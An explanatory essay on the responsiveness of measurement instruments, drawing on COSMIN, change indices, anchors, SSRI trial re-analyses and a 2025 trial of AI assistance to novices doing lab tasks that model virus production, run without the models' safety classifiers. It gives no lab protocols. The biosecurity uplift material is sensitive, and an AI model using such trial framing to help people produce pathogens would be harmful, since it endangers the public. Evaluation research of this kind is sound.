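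An instrument can be highly reliable and still miss a change. Suppose three models have true scores of 20, 50 and 80 on one benchmark, and rerunning a model moves its score by a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance between models is 900 and the noise variance is 9, so the reliability is 900 ÷ 909, or 0.99. On a second benchmark, the same models have true scores of 49, 50 and 51, with noise of 1 point, so the reliability is only 0.5. The noise in a before-and-after difference is 4.2 points on the first benchmark and 1.4 points on the second. If an intervention adds 5 points on either benchmark, the gain is therefore 1.2 times the noise on the first and 3.5 times the noise on the second. In *Measuring change over time*, Guyatt, Walter and Norman (1987) described both reliable but unresponsive instruments and responsive but unreliable ones, and proposed requiring responsiveness, as well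 as reliability and validity, of any instrument for measuring change.

Selecting questions for reliability can make a test worse at ranking people. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, cut an eight-question numeracy test to the four questions that contributed most to reliability. Reliability rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the share of possible distinctions between people that the test made fell from 92% to 56%.

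Most AI benchmarks are used to rank models, which makes them discriminative instruments. Testing an intervention with one is an evaluative use, and a benchmark's success at ranking models is weak evidence that it will detect the intervention's effect.

### Responsiveness as the validity of a change score

The most influential definition of responsiveness comes from COSMIN, a project to set standards for choosing health questionnaires. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, put proposals to a panel of 43 specialists over four rounds. The panel defined responsiveness as an instrument's ability to detect change over time in its construct, the quality it is meant to measure, such as pain. In one round, 84% agreed that responsiveness differs from validity only in that it concerns a change score rather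 than a single score.

On this definition, scores have to rise in the patients who got better, and by about as much as those patients improved, so a rise after treatment isn't enough. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because nobody has a perfect measure of pain to compare a questionnaire with. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, also from 2010, Mokkink and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictions. Before collecting data, the researcher states the direction and size of the relationships expected between changes on the instrument and changes on other measures. The panel advised against predictions about p-values, since these depend on how many people take part.

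Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick describe an early test of this kind. Researchers gave 42 patients a questionnaire on inflammatory bowel disease twice, a month apart, and made ten predictions. They expected changes in its emotional questions to correlate above 0.5 with changes on an established emotional scale, and the correlation was 0.76. They expected changes in its general symptom questions to correlate above 0.3 with changes in a disease activity index, but the correlation was 0.04. Three predictions were right, five correlations were slightly too low and two were much too low. Guyatt and colleagues called this moderate support for the questionnaire and wanted more data before anyone relied on it.

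### The indices and their formulas

Before COSMIN, most researchers judged responsiveness by dividing some measure of change by some measure of noise, and many still do. These are the common quantities:

| Quantity | Formula or definition |
|---|---|
| Effect size | mean change ÷ standard deviation of the scores before treatment |
| Standardised response mean (SRM) | mean change ÷ standard deviation of the changes |
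| Guyatt's index | minimal important difference ÷ standard deviation of the changes in stable subjects |
| Relative efficiency | (t for instrument 1 ÷ t for instrument 2)² |
| Smallest detectable change | 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement |
| Minimal important difference | the smallest difference that patients consider important |

The t in the relative efficiency is the paired t-statistic, which equals the SRM times the square root of the number of subjects. The relative efficiency of two instruments is therefore also the ratio of the sample sizes they need to detect the same change.

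The smallest detectable change is the amount by which one subject's score must move before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. The minimum detectable effect, by contrast, describes a whole study. Beaton, Bombardier and colleagues (2001), in *Looking for Important Change/Differences in Studies of Responsiveness*, estimate the standard error of measurement as the standard deviation of the initial scores times √(1 − reliability). The formula for the smallest detectable change multiplies this error by a factor that includes √2, because a change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error.

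COSMIN reserves "minimal important difference" for differences between patients and uses "minimal important change" for changes within a patient. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably.

### One intervention, two scores

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 50 tasks before and after extra training, and scores every answer both on a 0–10 rubric and as pass or fail. The rubric scores rise by 0.9 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. On the pass/fail score, three tasks go from fail to pass, one goes from pass to fail, and 46 stay the same. If these count as +1, −1 and 0, the mean change is 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.28.

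| | Rubric | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| SRM | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| t with 50 tasks | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Tasks needed for 80% power | 22 | 393 |

The last row uses the paired version of the planning formula, 7.85 ÷ SRM². The relative efficiency is (4.24 ÷ 1.00)², or 18, so the pass/fail score needs about 18 times as many tasks as the rubric. A researcher with only the pass/fail score would have reported a null result.

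The figure of 18 is very uncertain because the pass/fail result depends on only four tasks. The relative efficiency would have been about 10 if one more task had gone from fail to pass, and about 55 if one fewer had. A single small study can show which score is more sensitive but not by how much.

The other indices need more information. Suppose the rubric scores before training had a standard deviation of 3 across tasks, and rerunning the untrained model gave a reliability of 0.9. The effect size is the observed average gain of 0.9 divided by 3, or 0.3, which is half the SRM for the same data. The standard error of measurement is 3 × √0.1, or 0.95, and the smallest detectable change is 2.6 points, so a two-point gain on one task could easily be noise. The threshold for the average over 50 tasks is 2.6 ÷ √50, or about 0.37, and the observed gain is well above it. The changes between two runs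 of the untrained model have a standard deviation of 1.34. If users thought a one-point gain was the smallest worth having, Guyatt's index would be 1 ÷ 1.34, or 0.75.

In *Comparison of the responsiveness of the Foot Health Status Questionnaire*, Menz, Auhl and colleagues (2014) gave two questionnaires to the same 59 older people with foot pain, before and 16 weeks after supplying them with roomier shoes. The SRM was 0.50 for the pain questions in the Foot Health Status Questionnaire and 0.21 for those in the Manchester Foot Pain and Disability Index. The published t-values give a relative efficiency of 5.7. One likely reason for the Manchester questionnaire's lower SRM is that it offers only three answers ("none of the time", "on some days" and "on most/every day(s)"), which earlier researchers had criticized as too far apart.

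The same study shows how the choice of index can determine which instrument ranks as more responsive. Menz and colleagues ranked the Foot Health questionnaire's function questions second for responsiveness, after its pain questions. The Manchester questionnaire's function questions had a larger effect size (0.46 against 0.37) and a larger SRM (0.34 against 0.26), and scored lower only on Guyatt's index (0.41 against 1.22). As printed, the formula for that index takes the square root of a standard deviation, so the result depends on the units of the scale, and the Foot Health scale runs from 0 to 100 while the Manchester one is much shorter. Working back from the published figures and dividing by the standard deviation itself gives nearly equal values, about 0.30 for the Foot Health questions and 0.32 for the Manchester ones.

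### Anchors

Of the indices, only Guyatt's takes account of whether a change matters to anyone. To find out, researchers compare changes in score with an anchor, an outside indication of whether each subject has changed. The anchor is usually a question patients answer at the end of the study, such as whether they feel much better, somewhat better, the same or worse. Other studies use a different measurement. *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L and stroke impact scale 2.0 in stroke patients* counted patients as changed if they moved by at least 9.25 points on the Barthel Index, a score of everyday abilities, and as stable otherwise.

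Researchers can calculate a minimal important difference from an anchor in several ways. Menz and colleagues subtracted the average score change in people who reported no improvement from the average change in people who reported some. Lamu, Björkman and colleagues (2021), in *Validity and responsiveness of EQ-5D-5L and SF-6D*, studied 32 people who had their dental fillings removed. They averaged the score changes of patients who said they were "somewhat better" or "worse", reversing the sign for the latter. They also fitted a logistic regression that estimates the odds of improvement from the change in score, and found the change at which those odds equal the group's overall odds. An anchor is useful only if it is related to the score, and Lamu and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.30.

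Some researchers use half the standard deviation of the initial scores instead of an anchor. In the same study, this gave 0.108 for one of the two health scales and 0.048 for the other, compared with 0.118 and 0.064 from averaging over the anchor. The half-deviation rule doesn't account for what patients value, so agreement between the two methods is partly luck.

Researchers can also use anchors to check how well change scores distinguish subjects who improved from those who did not. The standard tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cut-off on the change score, the researcher calculates the sensitivity, which is the share of improved subjects above it, and the specificity, which is the share of unimproved subjects below it. Beaton and colleagues cite a study of back pain in which a change of 5 points on a disability questionnaire had a sensitivity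 of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.82 for important improvement. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for all the cut-offs. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen improved subject has a larger change score than a randomly chosen unimproved one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Responsiveness and clinically important differences of the Western Ontario Rotator Cuff*, a review of a shoulder questionnaire, applied the COSMIN criterion of an area of at least 0.70.

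In the invented example, suppose experts compare the old and new answers and judge that 25 of the 50 tasks improved. Suppose too that these 25 include the three tasks that went from fail to pass, but not the one that went from pass to fail. The pass/fail score is then never wrong about the direction of a change, but the area under the curve is only 0.58, because the other 46 tasks all have a change score of zero and the score can't show which of them improved.

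### Room at the ends of the scale

A questionnaire can't register improvement in someone who already has the top score, or decline in someone who already has the lowest. Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick cite hospital patients who had the lowest possible score on a general health survey and reported a year later that their health had worsened. They also cite patients who all had perfect scores on a scale of physical functioning but varied considerably on a broader measure of well-being.

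By convention, an instrument has a floor or ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents have the lowest or highest possible score. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, a study of a questionnaire about anti-clotting treatment, attributes this threshold to McHorney and Tarlov, who advised against using instruments that exceed it. Researchers still apply the rule in 2026, for example in *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*. However, *Health-related quality of life and experience measures, to assess patients' experiences* sets the threshold at 80% of the responses to an item.

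The Danish study also describes a better version of the rule that counts everyone within one smallest detectable change of the end of the scale. A subject that close to the top can't improve enough for the change to be distinguished from measurement error. On the invented rubric, the smallest detectable change is 2.6, so a task that starts at 8 or above has too little room for a detectable improvement. If 20 of the 50 tasks start there but only two of them start at 10, the ordinary rule counts 4% of tasks and finds no ceiling effect, while the stricter rule counts 40%.

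The rule is meaningless for a pass/fail score on a single task, because every result is at one end of the scale or the other. It makes sense only for totals over many tasks.

### Do effect sizes measure the treatment or the instrument?

In the checklist paper, Mokkink and colleagues reported that the COSMIN panel considered nearly all the traditional indices inappropriate as measures of responsiveness. The panel objected that effect sizes, SRMs and relative efficiency measure how much change a treatment or other event produced, and so reveal little about the quality of the instrument. It rejected the paired t-test for measuring significant change instead of valid change. It rejected Guyatt's index because the minimal important change concerns how to interpret a score, not whether the score is valid.

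Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, replied that the objection fails when researchers give two instruments to the same patients at the same times. The treatment is the same for both instruments, so any difference between the effect sizes must come from the instruments. Angst compared this to judging which of two cameras takes the sharper picture, which doesn't require knowing what the object is really like. Psychiatrists have compared the Hamilton depression scale with its own subscales in this way.

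Angst also criticized the alternative. Researchers can make any number of predictions, so the share that fail depends on when they stop. In a study of vision questionnaires that COSMIN used as a model, six of eight predictions about mobility failed, and the researchers rated responsiveness as poor because more than half had failed. The same rule would give a poor rating to the bowel disease questionnaire, for which seven of ten predictions failed, although Guyatt and colleagues saw moderate support for it. A prediction that one correlation will exceed another by at least 0.1 counts as equally successful whether the gap is 0.11 or 0.98. Some members of the COSMIN group had themselves recommended an approach in 2007 that they described as equivalent to Guyatt's index.

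The COSMIN researchers answered in the same article that an effect size of zero could mean either that the treatment did nothing or that the instrument is unresponsive. They accepted effect sizes if the researcher had predicted how large they would be. In their example, researchers expect a treatment to have a moderate effect, and three instruments give effect sizes of 0.8, 0.40 and 0.15. The instrument with 0.40 is probably the best, because the one with 0.8 seems to register change in people who haven't changed. The COSMIN researchers did not want to throw out the older studies, but thought they provided less evidence than people had assumed.

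Angst used algebra to argue that comparing two instruments needs no outside standard. If the instruments register changes of a and b and the true change is c, the difference between their errors is (a − c) − (b − c) = a − b. This shows which instrument registered more change, but the more accurate instrument is the one with the smaller absolute error, and identifying it requires c. If the true change is 0.5, an instrument that registers 0.4 is more accurate than one that registers 0.8.

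Some data also support COSMIN's position. Mokkink and colleagues' consensus paper cites an analysis of one questionnaire in which the effect size was 0.39, which they considered moderate, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The average score had changed, but individual score changes did not identify the patients who had changed according to the anchor. Responsiveness also varies with the treatment. In the shoe trial, scores on the questions about finding suitable footwear hardly changed, but in an earlier study they improved significantly after foot surgery. An effect size from either study alone would have been a misleading guide to how responsive those questions are.

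Angst's argument holds up best when both instruments measure the same thing and there is independent reason to think it changed. In the invented example, the relative efficiency of 18 could mean that the rubric detected better work that pass/fail scoring missed. It could also mean that the judge model applying the rubric gives longer answers higher scores and the training made answers longer. Comparing the two scores can't settle this, even on more tasks. Blind expert ratings could, as could testing a prediction stated in advance, such as that padding the old answers with irrelevant text should not raise the rubric score.

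COSMIN's objection is the more important one for an experiment with only one harness and a null result. An effect size of zero could mean that the intervention had no effect or that the harness failed to detect it, and no index computed from that experiment alone can show which.

### Tests that don't register good teaching

Education researchers, who face the same problem, call a test instructionally sensitive if its scores reflect how well students have been taught. They worry about tests that mostly reflect the knowledge and abilities students already had. In *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), the American testing specialist James Popham argued that the usual way of constructing tests makes them less sensitive to teaching. Test makers want to spread students out, so they favour questions that about half of students answer correctly and drop those that most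 answer correctly. If teachers teach a topic well, most students get its questions right, so test makers tend to drop those questions.

The standard statistics for choosing questions show how this happens. Argimon-Pallàs, Flores-Mateo and colleagues (2009), in *Study protocol of psychometric properties of the Spanish translation*, planned to validate a test of doctors' skill in using research evidence. One of their statistics is difficulty, the share of people who answer correctly, and they would revise or replace questions where it falls below 0.1 or above 0.9. Another is the discrimination index:

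discrimination = share correct among the top 27% of scorers − share correct among the bottom 27%

To find questions that respond to teaching, Cox and Vargas proposed a different index in 1966:

pre-to-post difference = share correct after teaching − share correct before teaching

Suppose 5% of students answer a question correctly before a course and 95% do afterwards. The pre-to-post difference is 0.90, close to the maximum. But under the difficulty rule, the question is too hard before the course and too easy after it. Its discrimination index after the course can't exceed 0.19, even if every student who gets it wrong is in the bottom 27%. A test maker who relied on difficulty and discrimination would throw out the question that is most sensitive to the teaching. Cox and Vargas found that the two ways of choosing questions gave substantially different results.

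The same thing can happen to AI benchmarks. If developers keep only the tasks that best separate existing models, they will drop tasks that every existing model fails, including any that a new training method would let models solve.

A pre-to-post difference may arise because students are older or remember the questions, so it is better to compare them with untaught students. A large difference may also mean that the teacher drilled the class on the test. To limit the effects of memory and coaching, Argimon-Pallàs and colleagues prepared two versions of the test with different scenarios and advised lecturers not to coach for it. Training a language model on the benchmark's own tasks is equivalent to coaching, and could make an unresponsive benchmark look highly responsive.

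Education researchers have studied this more in theory than in practice. Polikoff's 2010 review, *Instructional Sensitivity as a Psychometric Property of Assessments*, found that test developers and American states rarely, if ever, investigated whether their tests were sensitive to instruction. It sorted the available methods into those that use only scores, those that combine scores with teachers' reports of what they taught, and those that rely on expert judgement of the questions. The second group requires knowing what the intervention actually delivered, which is usually easier to find out in experiments on models than in education research.

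### Carrying the methods over to models

To use any of these indices on a harness, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a subject. In a medical study the subject is the patient, and the standard deviations describe variation between patients. In the invented example each task is a subject, so the SRM of 0.60 describes how consistent the gain is across tasks for one pair of models. The SRM also depends on how many times the researcher runs each task, so it means little without that number. Averaging ten runs per task before and after training would remove most of the rerun noise and raise the SRM to 1.13 without any change in the harness or the effect.

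To test whether a training method works in general, each subject should be an independently trained model. Training one model per arm then gives only one change score per arm, which isn't enough to calculate an SRM.

The researcher also needs something to replace the patient's own report. A patient can remember last month's pain, but a retrained model ordinarily has no record of how it behaved before. An outside judge is the obvious substitute, but the evidence on people who answer for patients is mixed. Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick describe a study in which terminally ill patients and their close relatives filled in the same questionnaire about the patient. Their answers correlated at 0.55, and half of the pairs differed by more than 6 points out of 100. Agreement was generally better on what others can observe, such as physical functioning.

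This is encouraging for models, because most interventions are meant to change behaviour, and a harness can record behaviour completely. The methods don't require self-report either. *Critical appraisal of patient-reported and clinician-reported outcome measures assessing functional outcomes* (2026) applies the COSMIN framework to clinicians' ratings and to tests of physical performance. But the anchor must be independent of the score. If the same judge model supplies both the rubric score and the verdict on whether an answer improved, its bias towards long answers will affect both and inflate the area under the ROC curve. Human experts who don't know which model wrote each answer are a better anchor, and a change of known size, introduced as a positive control, avoids the need for a judge.

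Someone also has to decide how large a difference must be to matter. COSMIN's panel thought that patients should decide, since the scores are about their health. A model has no comparable standing in most evaluations, so whoever will act on the result has to decide. On the same harness, a user may consider a two-point loss of accuracy trivial, while a safety team may consider a two-point rise in harmful answers unacceptable.

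Most model experiments compare two arms, whereas responsiveness usually refers to change over time. Beaton and colleagues distinguish studies that compare different people at one time, studies that follow the same people over time, and randomised trials, which compare the changes in one group with those in another. They warn that an instrument may do well at one kind of comparison but not at another. Patients recover, get worse or learn the questionnaire with or without treatment. A before-and-after effect size includes these changes, so researchers need a control group to separate them from the treatment's effect.

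Running the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks is closer to a before-and-after study of patients than to a comparison of two groups. Patients may recover or remember the test between measurements, but a model with fixed weights does neither, and a researcher can run both versions side by side. Scores can still drift if the harness changes, for example if the researcher scores the old model in March and the new one in June, after an update to the judge model. Rerunning the old model in June would reveal the drift.

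Using the same tasks in both arms also greatly reduces the sample size needed. In the invented example, the researcher needs 22 tasks if both versions of the model attempt the same ones. If each version gets its own random set, the variation in difficulty between tasks doesn't cancel out, and the planning formula gives 7.85 × (9 + 9) ÷ 0.9², or about 174 tasks per arm. When the intervention is an AI assistant and people do the work, the subject is again a person. People learn from their first attempt at a task, so a trial usually can't have the same person do it both with and without the assistant, and the trial loses much of the advantage of pairing.

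## Trials with people, scored coarsely and finely

In some trials with people, researchers have scored the same participants in more than one way, which shows how much a result depends on the score. In antidepressant trials, using a different score turned most of the negative results positive. In a 2025 trial of AI help with laboratory work, the main score showed no benefit, while more detailed scores suggested a modest one.

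### One symptom against seventeen

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are a class of antidepressants that includes fluoxetine and sertraline. About half of the trials in which drug companies compared them with placebo found no significant benefit, and some critics have taken this as a sign that the drugs don't work. Most of these trials used the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates 17 symptoms from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 4 and adds up the ratings for a total between 0 and 52.

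Hieronymus, Emilsson and colleagues (2015), in *Consistent superiority of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors over placebo*, obtained the individual records of 6,669 patients from 18 company trials and replaced the total score with a single item, the rating of depressed mood from 0 to 4. Of 32 comparisons between a drug and placebo, 18 showed no significant difference on the total score. Only three showed none on depressed mood, and every comparison that had been significant remained so. The average effect size, here the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, rose from 0.24 to 0.39.

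In one trial, the average total score fell from 23.4 to 14.1 over six weeks on both paroxetine and placebo. Depressed mood started at 2.9 in both groups and fell to 1.6 on paroxetine and 1.9 on placebo, a significant difference. In another trial, neither fluoxetine nor paroxetine beat placebo on the total score, which would normally suggest that the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. But both drugs beat placebo on depressed mood.

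These comparisons typically had about 110 patients per arm, which gives a trial a 43% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 and an 82% chance of detecting one of 0.39. The observed success rates were 44% on the total and 91% on depressed mood. The mixed results on the total are about what one would expect if the drugs had much the same effect in every trial and the total reflected it only weakly, even though the total has 53 possible values and the depressed mood item has only five.

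### How a total hides a change in its parts

Adding an item to a total adds that item's scatter, whether or not the treatment affects it. If k items have equal scatter and an average correlation of r with one another, the effect size of their sum is

(sum of the items' effect sizes) ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r)

In the pooled data from Hieronymus and colleagues, the largest effect sizes were 0.40 for depressed mood, 0.30 for psychic anxiety and 0.26 for guilt. Most sleep and bodily symptoms had effect sizes below 0.15, and three items were slightly negative. The 17 effect sizes add up to 2.30. With an average correlation of 0.2 between items, the formula gives 2.30 ÷ √(17 + 272 × 0.2), or 0.27, the effect size they found for the total. The 0.2 was chosen to fit that result, but it is plausible for such a mixed set of symptoms. If the drugs had improved only depressed mood, the total would have had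 an effect size of 0.05.

Patients also had little room to improve on some items. Before treatment, they averaged 2.8 out of 4 on depressed mood but only 0.3 out of 2 on weight loss and 0.2 out of 2 on insight (whether patients recognise that they are ill).

Other items cover side effects of the drugs. Patients on SSRIs were more likely than those on placebo to get worse on digestive symptoms, weight loss and sexual function, and these side effects cancelled part of the drugs' benefit in the total score. In the early weeks of treatment with duloxetine, a related antidepressant, they cancelled nearly all of it. *Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression* (Lisinski, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2019) pooled 13 trials with 3,575 patients. After one week, the effect size was 0.20 for depressed mood, −0.30 for digestive symptoms and −0.22 for weight loss, while the effect size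 for the total was 0.05 and not significant. By week eight, most of the side effects on the scale had faded, and the effect size for the total had reached 0.37, compared with 0.44 for depressed mood.

Side effects matter to patients, and a trial should report them. But a single total score can't distinguish a drug that lifts mood and upsets the stomach from one that does neither. An average across benchmarks has the same weakness if a training method improves some abilities and damages others.

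The Hamilton total is still more reliable than the score for depressed mood alone. Hieronymus and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement between raters was 0.82 for the total and 0.72 for depressed mood. They suggest that companies kept using the total because regulators were known to accept it and because copying the design of a successful trial was the safest route to approval.

### Moving the bar for improvement

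Many trials turn the Hamilton total into a pass/fail score by counting patients as responders if their total falls by at least half. Critics have argued that a cutoff near the middle of the distribution can make a trivial difference look large. If every patient on the drug improved by 50% and every patient on placebo by 49%, the response rates would be 100% and 0%.

Lisinski, Hieronymus and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of chosen cutoff on response rate differences* by moving the cutoff across the whole range, using data from 7,909 patients in 28 SSRI trials. The table's first four columns give some of their results, and the last is calculated with the planning formula for 80% power.

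| Required reduction in the total | SSRI | Placebo | Gap in points | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but no worsening | 95.1% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 630 |
| 20% | 82.7% | 72.2% | 10.5 | 240 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 52.4% | 13.3 | 210 |
| 50% | 54.6% | 42.1% | 12.5 | 250 |
| 70% | 28.7% | 20.0% | 8.7 | 380 |
| 80% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 5.5 | 570 |
| 90% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 1.6 | 3,300 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0 | No number is enough |

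The choice of cutoff makes little difference between 20% and 60%. But a trial that counted only patients with no remaining symptoms as successes would find no effect, even with the same patients and drugs.

The highest cutoff's distance from the average explains only part of that zero difference. The response rates at the 50% cutoff correspond to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations on a bell curve, which would raise a placebo rate of 1.6% to about 3.4%. The observed rate didn't rise at all, probably because reaching the highest cutoff depends on more than depression. Healthy volunteers average about three points on the Hamilton scale, and side effects add points in treated patients, so even people who are well rarely score zero. On depressed mood alone, 27.1% of patients on SSRIs had no symptoms left, compared with 15.7% of those on placebo.

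To test the critics' clustering argument, Lisinski and colleagues removed patients within ten percentage points of the 50% cutoff. If those patients had produced the gap, it should have shrunk, but it grew from 12.5 to 14.0 percentage points. Clustering therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the critics are right that a response rate can make an effect sound large. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations is only about two points on the 52-point scale.

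### The case against the re-analyses

Hieronymus's group reported in a later paper that SSRIs improved a subset of the Hamilton items however severe the depression was at the start. The group concluded that it was misleading to call antidepressants useless in non-severe depression. Horowitz and Taylor (2019) replied in *How do we determine whether antidepressants are useful or not?* that remaining uncertainties should temper this conclusion.

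Hieronymus and colleagues chose the depressed mood item after the trials had ended, which is one source of uncertainty. Reporting whichever of 17 items the drug does best on exaggerates the drug's effect. They gave other reasons for their choice: depressed mood was the most severe symptom at the start, the American regulator gave it particular weight, and it is one of two key symptoms in the standard definition of depression. But earlier studies had placed it among the three or four most responsive items, so the choice was not independent of the results.

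Chance can't explain much of depressed mood's advantage over the total score. With 6,669 patients, the standard error of an item's pooled effect size is about 0.03. Picking the best of 17 equally responsive items would inflate its effect size by only about 0.05, whereas depressed mood beat the total by 0.13. The duloxetine trials were a fairer test, because the group had singled out depressed mood before analysing them. Depressed mood still had an advantage in those trials, but it was smaller, at 0.07 by week eight. At that point, a trial using the total would have needed about 1.4 times as many patients to detect the drug's effect as one using depressed mood. For the SSRI trials, the corresponding ratio is 2.6, based on the average effect sizes.

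Both re-analyses also published every item's result, which makes selective choice easier to spot. *Consistent superiority of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors over placebo* (2015), a commentary named after the first re-analysis, goes further and calls for research on individual symptoms of depression.

Unblinding is harder to rule out. Side effects may show patients and clinicians who is taking the drug, and their expectations could then influence the mood rating. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't control for this. In the duloxetine data, patients who reported no side effects still did better than those on placebo, with an effect size of 0.36, compared with 0.44 for patients who reported some. This suggests that unblinding isn't the whole explanation, though patients without side effects are not a random sample of those who took the drug. The gap at the 50% cutoff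 was also larger at adequate SSRI doses (18.1 points) than at low ones (7.9 points). A real drug effect would produce this pattern, but so might the more frequent side effects at higher doses.

A detectable improvement may also be too small to matter. An effect size of 0.40 on depressed mood is about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which Hieronymus and colleagues call "merely moderate". They argue that several features of the trials, such as low doses and a six-week endpoint, reduced the effect. One of them had received fees from the antidepressant makers Eli Lilly and Lundbeck. Researchers would need an anchor to find out whether an improvement of this size is worth having.

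The re-analyses are strong evidence that the Hamilton total is less responsive than its mood item, but weaker evidence that SSRIs help patients much. If unblinding produced the whole difference in mood ratings, the negative results on the total would not have missed a real drug effect.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Human uplift trials measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. Developers and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone do harm. By early 2025, language models were outscoring experts on many written biology tests, but few studies had tested whether the models helped beginners with laboratory work.

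*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

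The preregistered main outcome was pass/fail, and participants passed only if they completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) passed.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
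| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up task) | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| RNA quantification (extra task) | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |

The main outcome required participants to complete all three core tasks. If success on each task had been independent, about one person in the internet arm would have completed all three, but five did because successes were concentrated in the same people. The outcome was still rare, because 88% of that arm failed at virus production.

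### How much help the trial could have detected

The trial used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an advantage in the AI arm and so lowers the 1.96 in the planning formula to 1.645. For 80% power, the difference between the arms has to be about 2.49 standard errors. With 6.6% in the internet arm and about 76.5 people per arm, a completion rate of 20% in the AI arm just meets that condition:

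0.20 − 0.066 ≈ 2.49 × √((0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76.5)

AI access would therefore have had to triple the completion rate for the trial to detect an effect reliably. With an ordinary two-sided test, the required rate would have been about 22%. With the exact test the researchers used, the AI arm needed 13 completions for a significant result, given five in the internet arm.

Hong and colleagues similarly report that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion (a completion rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling. They had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish, a difference that about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect.

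The result does rule out the 21.6-point effect in the plan. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favour of the AI arm. But the result doesn't rule out a doubling of the rate, since the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Outside forecasters also expected a larger effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. If the superforecasters had been exactly right, the trial would have had only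 about a 46% chance of detecting the difference.

In the internet arm, 55% of people completed cell culture. The same power calculation gives a detectable rate of 74% for this task, only about a third higher. This is one reason cell culture came closest to a significant result, though the AI may also have helped most there.

### Finer scores for the same people

Hong and colleagues preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. More people in the AI arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 64%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). Ten people in each arm reached it in virus production. None of these differences was significant.

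They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports 16 of 17 steps in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, so the total depends on how the steps are defined.

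The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the whole task. The same people also attempted all the tasks. The evidence is therefore closer to four related observations than to 22 independent coin tosses, which would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 trials.

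A better analysis scores each person by the furthest step they reached. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these scores for each task and estimated the probability that AI access helped people get further. The probabilities ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. All the estimates favored AI access, but most would fall short of the usual standard for significance.

The researchers also pooled the pass/fail results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the estimate is 1.32 because the statistical model also uses the other results. That is reasonable if AI help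 is similar across tasks, but the chat records give some reason to doubt that it is. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the AI models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The cloning results also show a risk of scoring individual steps. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but the two arms asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A score that gives credit for making a request will rise when people act faster, even if they are no closer to success.

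### Two readings of the trial

The main outcome may have been too rare to show a modest benefit. Active Site points out that with about 6% of people succeeding, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If AI access had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, matching the pooled estimate of 1.42, an arm of 77 people would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of four or fewer completions. Detecting that rise with 80% power would require nearly 1,200 people per arm.

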